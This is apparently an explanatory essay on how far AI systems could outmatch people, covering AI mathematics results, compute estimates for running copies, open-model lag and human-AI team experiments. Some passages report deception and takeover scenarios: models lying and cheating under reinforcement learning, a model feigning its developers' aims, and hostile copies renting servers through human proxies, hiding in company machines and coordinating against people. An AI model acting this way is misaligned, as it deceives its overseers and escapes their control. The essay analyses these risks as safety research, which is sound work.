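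Those failures do not establish a limit on what AI can do. The models had to translate their proofs into Lean, which can be a larger job than finding them. When an OpenAI model resolved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, its proof ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month, so the September scores were a poor guide to what AI could do a few weeks later.

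For that release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and claims that it solved at least 372 of them, about 9%. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that only 127 of the solutions came with Lean code and that OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that most of the work used a single prompt and that each solution took three hours of computing on average. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results, including an unpublished 1,147-page proof.

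Lean code doesn't remove every doubt either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, does not match its paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. Some of the other claims may fail once mathematicians have read them, but the strict version of the ceiling could hold only if nearly all of them failed, along with Epoch's own verified proofs.

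Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's mathematical results as an "existence proof" that it can contribute significantly to research. These results show that a system that starts from human text can produce more than the text contains. They don't show what imitation alone could achieve, because OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. They also don't show that AI is better than the best mathematicians in general. Many Erdős problems never attracted much attention, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians are still trying to understand what makes these problems different.

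The results also count against part of *Limits to Learning*, which treats the need for new data as an almost insurmountable barrier to new knowledge. In Epoch's test the models had no new observations, only an offline collection of papers and some software, and Astra still proved something that nobody had known. Much knowledge evidently lies in the unexplored consequences of what people have already written. The essay's argument is much stronger for tasks without a fast automatic checker. No program can check within seconds whether a plan to win an election or a war contains an error. Records of human failures would help an AI with such plans, but beyond what those records cover, it would have to try things and sometimes fail in public.

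### Whether human data brings human aims

If AI learns human abilities by imitation, it might also pick up human concepts and aims. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do, and a system that learned values from examples might likewise miss very little. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the aims its developers want.

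People who expect AI to develop alien aims often cite evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so AI may also end up with aims its developers never intended. Pope replies that evolution produced a brain that learns from its own rewards, such as food and pain, which are not based on the number of descendants, and that evolution did not correct what the brain learned during a lifetime. Developers, by contrast, adjust the model itself when it behaves badly. Pope considers learning within one human lifetime a much better comparison for AI training. He also expects current methods of shaping a model's behaviour to keep working through most technical advances with ordinary engineering work, although methods that rely on a model's internal structure may not.

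Byrnes, unlike Yudkowsky, reaches a far bleaker conclusion without the evolution analogy. He is worried about what replaces imitation. Someone who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and that queuing gets it, but this doesn't make the observer want to queue. A model in pretraining instead learns to continue Ahmed's story as Ahmed. Grace's comparison therefore suits a model that imitates, but a model whose behaviour comes from rewards could know human values perfectly without sharing them. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* draws nearly the same line, between systems trained to be human-like and agents trained to be "as competent as possible".

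Today's models combine both kinds of training. In Byrnes's account, pretraining produces mostly decent behaviour because most of the people it imitates are decent. Training on ratings removes rudeness and incoherence, but raters can't tell sincere helpfulness from pretence. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever passes the check, including cheating if the check has a flaw. He cites reports from heavy users that newer models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. These reports are weak evidence, and he says that some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks, which developers can fix.

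Byrnes concludes that developers must choose between models that keep imitating, which will stay near the human record, and models that go beyond it by learning from results, which will lose the source of their human-like aims. The commenter who doubted his account of imitation also objected to this conclusion, arguing that a model that begins from a human base might keep human-like aims as it learns from results, much as human inventors keep their social instincts while pursuing results. The mathematics of 2026 casts doubt on the claim that imitating models will stay near the human record, at least where answers are easy to check, so more now depends on whether the commenter is right that learning from results might preserve human-like aims. Proofs can't settle that, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on the aims of the system that found it.

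## Advantages AI systems have that early humans lacked

Early humans gained a large advantage over chimpanzees even though every one of them had to be born, fed and taught. AI systems avoid most of those limits, so they could be more dangerous than the chimpanzee comparison suggests if people had to face them without AI. But people will have AI too, so these advantages won't give AI systems an edge over them.

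### Copies, speed and size

A trained model is a file of parameters. Anyone who has the file can load it onto more chips and get a second system with the same abilities as the first. A surgeon can't copy her skills this way, however well she teaches. Accurate copying lets a group keep its skills, and copying a file is almost perfectly accurate.

Models can also work faster than the human mind. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts human thought at around 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines powerful AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he acknowledges that the physical world may limit it.

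How much the slow parts of a job hold AI back depends on the job. If a share *f* of the work has to happen at its old pace and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster. When a tenth of the job can't speed up and the rest goes a hundred times faster, the whole job goes about nine times faster, and speeding up the rest even more can't take the gain past ten times. Anthropic's examples of the slow parts, repeated in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, include that nobody can learn early what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues, however, that abundant thinking would make each experiment more informative, and that fields such as mathematics and computer science need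 few experiments.

A human brain also has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy its owner gets from food. Developers can enlarge a model for as long as they can pay for chips and electricity, and a larger model can absorb more of the human record. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, a person would need about 11,400 years to read a trillion tokens, and models train on trillions. Every copy of a model has been trained on all of that text, whereas a human society has to divide the reading among specialists.

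### Shared lessons and new designs

What one copy of an AI model learns can reach all the others, but not automatically. A copy's parameters do not normally change while it is in use, so whatever it works out during a task stays in the text of that task and is lost unless somebody saves it. A developer can collect those records, train the model on them and update every copy, so that copies that never encountered the problem can solve it. Copies can also leave notes for one another, as people do. Epoch AI suggests that millions of AI workers sharing knowledge in these ways might pick up missing skills very quickly.

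However, a commenter on an essay from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes pointed out that a system that kept improving itself might have to keep retraining, spending a large fraction of its training cost each time. Copies are cheap to run today partly because they don't learn as they go. Retraining can also spread bad lessons as widely as good ones.

The best-documented advantage is that AI systems can be redesigned quickly. Evolution took millions of years to produce humans, while AI developers release new models several times a year. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* compares models by log-perplexity, the average penalty for a model's predictions on text it has not seen. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models, which are strong at mathematics and cybersecurity, score below 0.8. According to the post, nobody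 could be sure beforehand that these abilities would appear at those scores. Developers can therefore succeed in building a better predictor without choosing what else it will be able to do. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether AI is already speeding up this work, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

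### How many copies one training run could support

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. The number of copies is the computing rate during training divided by the rate one copy needs. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 24 times the total that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives for GPT-4, would require about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second if it lasted 100 days. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same chips can run about 58,000 copies at once.

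The weak point is the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts, considered four methods of estimation, and thought it more likely than not that this rate is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given suitable software. His estimate is about brains, so it is weak evidence of how much computation any particular model uses. Karnofsky assumed a tenth of that rate, which he described as well within the margin of error.

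Another way to estimate the computing power one copy needs is to count tokens. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At the speed of human thought, one copy would use about 10¹² operations a second, roughly a thousandth of Carlsmith's rate. But a model may need many more tokens than a person would to do the same work. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, so a copy that keeps pace with a person would need more operations per second.

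| What one copy needs | Operations per second | Copies on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the rate in Carlsmith | 10¹⁶ | 5,800 |
| The rate in Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 58,000 |
| The rate in Cold Takes | 10¹⁴ | 580,000 |
| Tokens used on hour-long software tasks, from Epoch AI | 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 350,000 to 21 million |
| Tokens at the speed of human thought, from Epoch AI | 8 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹² | 12 million to 69 million |

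The answer therefore varies by a factor of more than ten thousand. The figures in the last two rows are probably too high, because chips that answer requests spend much of their time waiting for data. They are also based on GPT-5 doing tasks it can already do. A model that matched people at everything might need far more tokens, or far more computing per token.

Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, uses a different method and gets an estimate near the middle. He estimates that an H100, a common AI chip, can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour on tasks that models already solve. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so his figure implies at least 116,000 copies.

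Published estimates of how many AI workers existing chips could run can match by coincidence. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could run 7 million "digital workers" on its 2025 hardware, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. A few months later, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated 6.8 million for the whole world, assuming that each worker writes about 100 tokens a second, some twelve times the speed of human thought. Running each copy faster leaves chips for fewer copies, so hardware that could run 58,000 copies at human speed could run at most 5,800 at ten times that speed.

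The Cold Takes essay estimates that several hundred million copies could each work for a year. The figure is that high mainly because the essay assumes a training run two thousand times larger, around 2036. One reader objected that a developer who had spent everything on training could not afford to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that if an expensive gamble had just produced human-level AI, investors would probably provide at least as much money again.

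Anthropic has published a count of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is about half of 58,000, but the comparison means little because the count leaves out Anthropic's customers and measures how many agents the staff were using rather than how many the chips could run. It also doesn't measure how fast each agent worked. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each made one about every 80 seconds, which doesn't look like a hundred times human speed, although a single decision may involve a lot of work. The count does show that one company already routinely runs tens of thousands of copies at once.

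Even 58,000 AI researchers would be a small addition to the roughly ten million people who work in research. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of copies at a given level of ability can grow about 25-fold a year, because models become cheaper to run and companies buy more chips. At that rate, 58,000 copies would grow to outnumber human researchers in about nineteen months. In the paper's conservative case of fivefold growth a year, this would take a little over three years. However, customers also compete for those chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

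### What a headcount leaves out

Because 58,000 copies of an AI model all come from one file, their errors are less independent than those of 58,000 separate experts. If the errors of *n* judges have a correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging the answers of 58,000 copies is about as good as averaging those of ten independent judges. On a question that the model misunderstands, the correlation may be close to 1, in which case the other 57,999 copies add almost nothing to the first.

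Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, arrives at the same number for a different reason. He told Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each run a million copies of their few smartest AIs, "there's basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. He is concerned about power, since all those copies would act on the values of ten minds or fewer. This uniformity is also a weakness, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and people who own a copy can look for such tricks in advance.

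Extra copies of an AI system help when their errors are random. The copies can try different approaches, and only one has to succeed when a computer can check the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved more of Epoch AI's Erdős problems partly in this way.

Copies also depend on hardware that people own. If each copy needed the full output of one H100, 58,000 copies would draw about 29 megawatts for the chips alone, based on the blog Strange Loop Canon's figure of 500 watts per chip. The blog also reports that H100s last one to three years in heavy use and that about 9% fail each year at Meta's rate of use. At that failure rate, people would have to deliver and install about 5,200 replacement chips a year, or fourteen a day. Early humans did not depend on chimpanzees, or anyone else, for this kind of upkeep.

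AI systems could cover their own running costs if they could sell their work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer might cost $50 to $100. At those prices, running 58,000 copies would cost $0.5 billion to $5 billion a year. That is far more than an AI could quietly steal, but copies that could sell their work would earn several times what they cost. For this reason, the Cold Takes essay argues that unplugging the servers probably wouldn't stop them. AI systems could persuade or pay people to rent servers in their own names, or pretend to work for a company while using its machines for something else.

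The essay also concedes that people who noticed could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. A hostile population of copies would therefore need secrecy or human allies before its numbers gave it much of an advantage, so it would start from a weaker position than the essay's headline figure suggests. It would also face computing power controlled by others, since the leading developers don't yet use most AI computing power, according to another Epoch AI headline from May 2026.

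A million AI instances answering a million customers do not form a society, because they share no plan, savings or memory unless somebody gives them the means. Amodei writes that copies could work together as people do, and asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million inhabitants. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems coordinate against people. When readers asked why they would, he replied that this seemed at least reasonably likely if developers made them all in similar ways. Experiments are needed to find out whether copies cooperate in practice, because the number of chips does not settle it.

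Even when researchers cooperate willingly, adding more research effort brings diminishing returns, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work and the easiest discoveries are made first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in total research effort over that decade. The paper still considers such a decade more likely than not, because it expects the number and ability of AI researchers to grow by much more than that.

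### Which advantages favour only an AI acting alone

People who have AI also have almost every advantage on the list. A company or government with a model can copy it, enlarge it and use its knowledge of the human record. Redesign and shared learning favour a model's owners even more, because these require large clusters and the saved records of many copies. An AI that escaped with only its own file would keep its abilities but lose the process that improved them, at least until it obtained a great many chips. Users who rent a model depend on its developer for all of this, so the advantage may go to a few companies rather than to people in general.

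Copying makes an AI acting alone harder to eliminate, an advantage its owners don't gain. Deleting one copy achieves little if another is running elsewhere, so people who wanted to be rid of a hostile AI would have to find every copy, including any stored on a disk and not running. Chimpanzees never had this problem with humans, because killing a person removes that person's knowledge and plans.

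Speed is the other exception. When a person has to approve each step, a human-AI team works at that person's speed, while an AI acting alone doesn't have to wait. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In the formula above, review is the share *f* that can't be sped up. An opponent that skips review could finish a hundred rounds while the team finished nine or ten.

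People can remove the delay of human approval by letting their own AI act without it, and Anthropic has partly done so. An automated monitor screens every action of its agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. This makes supervision fast enough to keep up with 30,000 agents. But people see almost none of what the agents do, so they keep the advantage of speed only if both the agents and the monitor are reliable.

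## How far behind the humans' own AI would be: calculations from measured trends

The fairest comparison for an advanced AI is a person with the latest AI tools. Grace argues that as long as people keep getting new AI abilities as tools, an AI acting alone may never be overwhelmingly better than they are at important tasks. She doesn't claim the two would be equal, since an AI acting alone can use the final goal to guide every step, while a tool that does one part of the job cannot. People also use tools less smoothly than their own skills, although this hardly matters for a large one-off decision, where getting out a calculator takes almost no time by comparison. There may also be no tool version if training a capable enough system always produces an agent.

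The size of the gap depends on how many months people's AI is behind the strongest AI (the lag) and on how fast the strongest AI is improving. If some measure of ability doubles every *D* months and the lag is *L* months, the strongest AI scores 2^(*L*/*D*) times as high as people's AI on that measure.

### Two measures of ability

The first measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that METR predicts an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt every task about eight times, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon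 of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. This means o3 completes about half of the tasks that take an expert that long, however long o3 itself works on them.

The same paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. It also notes that all the tasks were in software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. The longest task took people 16 hours, so any claim about horizons of weeks is an extrapolation.

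The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. As Globaia explains, the units are arbitrary, so a score is informative only in comparison with another model's. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) came out. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which starts the faster period in April 2024, is 15 points a year.

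If the index rises 14 points a year while the time horizon doubles every four months, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. This conversion is rough because nobody has shown that the two measures move together model by model.

### How far open models trail

Almost anyone can get an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters for others to download and run. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed models on each day from January to May 2026 and found that the open-weight models were four months behind on average. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

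Epoch also measured the gap in points, which averaged 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Four months of progress at 14 points a year is 4.7 points. The two figures differ mainly because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed model unless the closed one was significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months, or 7 points. Six months seems the better figure for judging who would win a contest, because a model that might be equal is usually a little worse.

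The lag also depends on the benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's scores, the best closed model had passed GLM-5.2's level about seven months before GLM-5.2 was released.

Epoch's later scores, collected on 1 September, don't suggest that the lag is growing steadily. The open model Kimi K3 came out on 16 July with a score of 157.3. Closed models first passed that level on 5 March, a little over four months earlier, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5, had a score of 162.5. By 1 September no open model in Epoch's list had beaten Kimi K3, so the lag had grown to about six months. The lag will keep rising and falling like this, and a crisis could come when it is short or when it is long.

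Epoch gives two reasons its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag also varies by field. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it is six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics processor lagged the frontier by a year or less.

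### What a lag is worth

The table applies the formula to several lags. The last three columns show how many times longer the strongest AI's time horizon would be than that of the AI that people have.

| Lag | Index points, at 14 a year | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 1.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 months | 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 64 |
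| 9 months | 10.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 512 |
| 12 months | 14 | 3.3 | 8 | 4,096 |

Suppose the strongest AI can do half of the tasks that take an expert a 40-hour week. If the AI that people have is four months behind, and the task length AI can handle doubles every four months, it can do half of the tasks that take 20 hours. That disadvantage is nothing like the one chimpanzees face. If the task length doubled every month, the same lag would leave people with AI that can do half of the tasks that take two and a half hours. The task length would also grow from a week to about eighty years of work within twelve months, so a few months of lag would matter far more than it does now.

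At the rates measured so far, people facing the first modestly superhuman AI would have AI that was the strongest in the world four to six months earlier. That AI would probably be nearly as capable as the best humans, whereas chimpanzees had nothing equivalent when they faced humans.

### Models that developers hold back

Epoch counts from release dates, so any time a developer spends using a model privately adds to the lag. If a company kept its best model to itself for three months, people who rely on open models would trail it by about nine months instead of six. OpenAI has already used an unreleased model to produce its October mathematics results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply to use Mythos for work in those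 fields. Someone defending a hospital's computers without approval to use Mythos would trail further in cybersecurity than a score for general ability suggests.

Developers' own staff can use a new model before anyone else, but if the newest model is the one causing trouble, they would need to rely on an earlier one. Epoch's list has thirteen successive record-holders from September 2024 to June 2026, so a new one arrived every 53 days on average. The next-best model was therefore usually about two months behind, as shown in the first row of the table. People with access to the leading companies' previous models would be much better placed than people with open models, but they would lose that advantage if those companies cut off access in a crisis.

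### Whether progress will speed up

A sixteenfold gap requires monthly doubling, and the usual argument for expecting a rate close to that is that AI will do AI research. Anthropic, using its own models as raters, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is the first public model OpenAI has rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

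Neither fact is a measurement of pace, but the formula for a job that only partly speeds up gives a sense of scale. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A four-month doubling time would become three months, and a four-month lag would mean a factor of 2.5 instead of 2. To reach monthly doubling, research would have to go four times as fast, so AI would have to do at least three quarters of the work instantly. This calculation treats research as a fixed list of jobs, but cheap AI labour might also do useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. On the other hand, some of the work is waiting for training runs, which more researchers cannot shorten.

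The index shows no sign of further acceleration so far. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the best score rose by 13.4 points, or 14.8 a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 12.5 points, or 14.9 a year. The rate barely changed even though AI came to write much more of its developers' code over those two periods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and its effect on the pace of internal research as "in line with current trends".

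This evidence is reassuring about the past but much weaker about the next year. Research that Claude led in August would affect models released months later, so its effects would not yet appear in Epoch's trend, where the latest record dates from June. The phrase "in line with current trends" could also describe a trend that is already accelerating. Outsiders have little to check that claim against, because Anthropic redacted so much of the assessment that METR published in November. Steady progress is the better guess for models due soon, but a doubling time of two or three months in 2027 would not be surprising.

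Even then, the gap would widen only if followers failed to speed up too. If every developer's research went twice as fast, a four-month lag might shrink to two months, leaving the strongest AI as far ahead in capability as before. Followers can also use AI for research and learn from what the leaders publish and release. The dangerous case is a leader that speeds up using a model it keeps private, because rivals can't use that model or study its answers. Past data are weak evidence on this. Epoch's average lag stayed at three to four months while the pace of progress about doubled, which suggests that the lag doesn't automatically shrink in proportion, but the earlier average covers both slow and fast years.

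### From scores to power

A large gap in scores can mean only a small gap in power. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a modest gain for such a large difference in test scores. She also points out that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Existing forks, for example, already provide most of the value a fork could. A small advantage can matter more in competition, where the result depends on relative ability. A 5-point lead might make almost no difference in running a farm but help a good deal in a lawsuit.

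People can also make up for some of a gap by buying more attempts. If their AI solves a problem 25% of the time and the strongest AI solves it 50% of the time, three independent attempts by the weaker AI will include at least one success 58% of the time. That is better than one attempt by the strongest AI, provided someone can recognise the right answer. Weaker models are often much cheaper. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scores less than 0.5% below GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. But extra attempts don't help with a decision that people can make only once, or when the attempts all fail for the same reason.

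The larger omission is trust. Grace argues that people cannot be sure what an AI system values or how it will behave, so they have reason to prefer a human with simpler tools even if the AI is somewhat better at the job. She presents this as a disadvantage for AI in competing with people, but it also disadvantages people who need AI to compete. If they doubt the tools that trail the strongest AI by four months, they must use them anyway, check their work, or go back to something older.

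In that case the relevant lag is the time since the last model that people had good reason to trust, which could be much longer than the open-weight lag. If it were two years, the gap at current rates would be 28 index points, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and a factor of 64 in time horizon if the horizon doubles every four months. Work on verifying AI systems could therefore close more of the gap than releasing open models sooner. Cutting the open-weight lag from six months to four would narrow the gap by about 2 points. If the last trusted model is two years old, learning that a six-month-old model is safe to rely on would narrow it by 21.

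## Experiments that pair people with AI

The lag indicates how good people's AI would be, but people also have to use it well. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which a person and an AI system do a task together. The results depend heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task alone, which is bad news for people who want to stay useful as AI improves.

### Three periods

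*Cyborg Periods* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2023) argues that a field of work can pass through up to three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, although AI may start to help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have comparable power but different strengths, so a human-AI team beats either one alone. In the AI period, a team does about as well as the AI alone, or worse. Chess and Go provide a long record of all three. As of 2023, the essay put programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period and high-level decisions in organisations in the human period. Fields can change at different times, and some may never reach the AI period.

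A commenter on the essay argued that a team is certain to do at least as well as its AI only in an idealised case, even though the person could always accept the AI's answer. Suppose the person's advice is much worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time, and nobody can reliably pick out the other 0.1%. Then almost every time the person overrules the AI, the result gets worse.

The same commenter proposed telling the periods apart by asking how to divide a $1,000 project budget between human labour and AI to get the best result. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, both should get some, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse.

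To pass the test, a person must do more than improve an AI's work. A reviewer who catches a few mistakes still fails if spending the same money on extra computing would have caught more. The test measures skill rather than control. The commenter noted that even in the AI period people would need to tell a well-aligned AI what they want, and was unsure which period that belongs to. A field could therefore enter the AI period while people still decided what the AI was for, as long as the AI did what they asked.

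### What the experiments find on average

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. To compare a test of bird identification with a test of essay writing, researchers convert each result to an effect size. One effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), adjusted slightly for small samples. If people average 60 without AI and 66.4 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, then *g* is 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

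*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

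Comparing a team with its better partner is slightly unfair to the team, because researchers identify the better partner from the same scores they use in the comparison, and luck tends to raise whichever score comes out higher. This bias matters when the two partners perform about equally well, but it can't explain large losses by teams when one partner is far ahead.

| Group of results, 2024 | Team compared with the better partner (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
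|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. People alone identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. People alone classified birds correctly 81% of the time, and with the AI they reached 90%, better than either alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems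 in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so someone who judged the AI poorly could easily reject its correct answers.

A modestly superhuman AI would by definition be the stronger partner, so the −0.54 is the more relevant figure for people who face one. It measures how much performance drops when a person makes the final decision, a loss people can avoid if they trust their AI enough to let it decide.

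The results for creative work are more hopeful, but they rest on only 34 effect sizes, and the average gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative tasks benefit because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, both partners answered the whole question. Only three experiments gave each partner separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could also be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanation, made no significant difference.

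Most of these experiments used older systems that sort things into categories, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a new meta-analysis of generative AI, which writes text or makes images. AI agents search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The 26 October run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.35).

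Teams still fall short of the better partner, even though the AI systems are very different. The results don't establish that teams are getting worse. The confidence interval for the newer figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one. When the researchers removed outliers, the figures were −0.25 in 2024 and −0.20 in 2026.

The −0.35 comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The rest, more than 90% of all the effect sizes, can't show whether the person added anything to the AI's work. Researchers who did test the AI alone may also have chosen tasks where they expected it to do well.

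Using AI agents adds another source of error. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an agent running on another company's model checked random samples. This agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which papers to include, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. These checks are small, but they make it unlikely that data extraction errors produced the main result.

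In the new analysis, AI helped people most where it was better than they were, and crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) gained less than others. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, compared with both people alone and the better of the two partners. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

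### Why overlapping errors limit a team

A person can improve on an AI's answers only by being right where the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a person gets 80 right. If the person also misses all 10 questions the AI misses, the AI is right whenever the two disagree, so choosing between their answers can't score above 90. If the person misses only two of those 10, always choosing the right answer when they disagree would score 98.

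Nobody chooses perfectly, however. With two shared mistakes, the person and the AI disagree on 26 questions, of which the person gets 8 right and the AI gets 18 right. To beat the AI alone, the person must correct more of its mistakes than they add by overruling it when it is right, so they must be more than 2.25 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. The table shows how this ratio rises as more of the mistakes overlap.

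| AI's 10 mistakes that the person shares | Correlation of errors | Best possible team score | Disagreements where the person is right | Disagreements where the AI is right | How much likelier the person must be to overrule the AI when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98 | 8 | 18 | More than 2.25 times |
| 5 | 0.25 | 95 | 5 | 15 | More than 3 times |
| 8 | 0.5 | 92 | 2 | 12 | More than 6 times |
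| 10 | 0.67 | 90 | 0 | 10 | Impossible |

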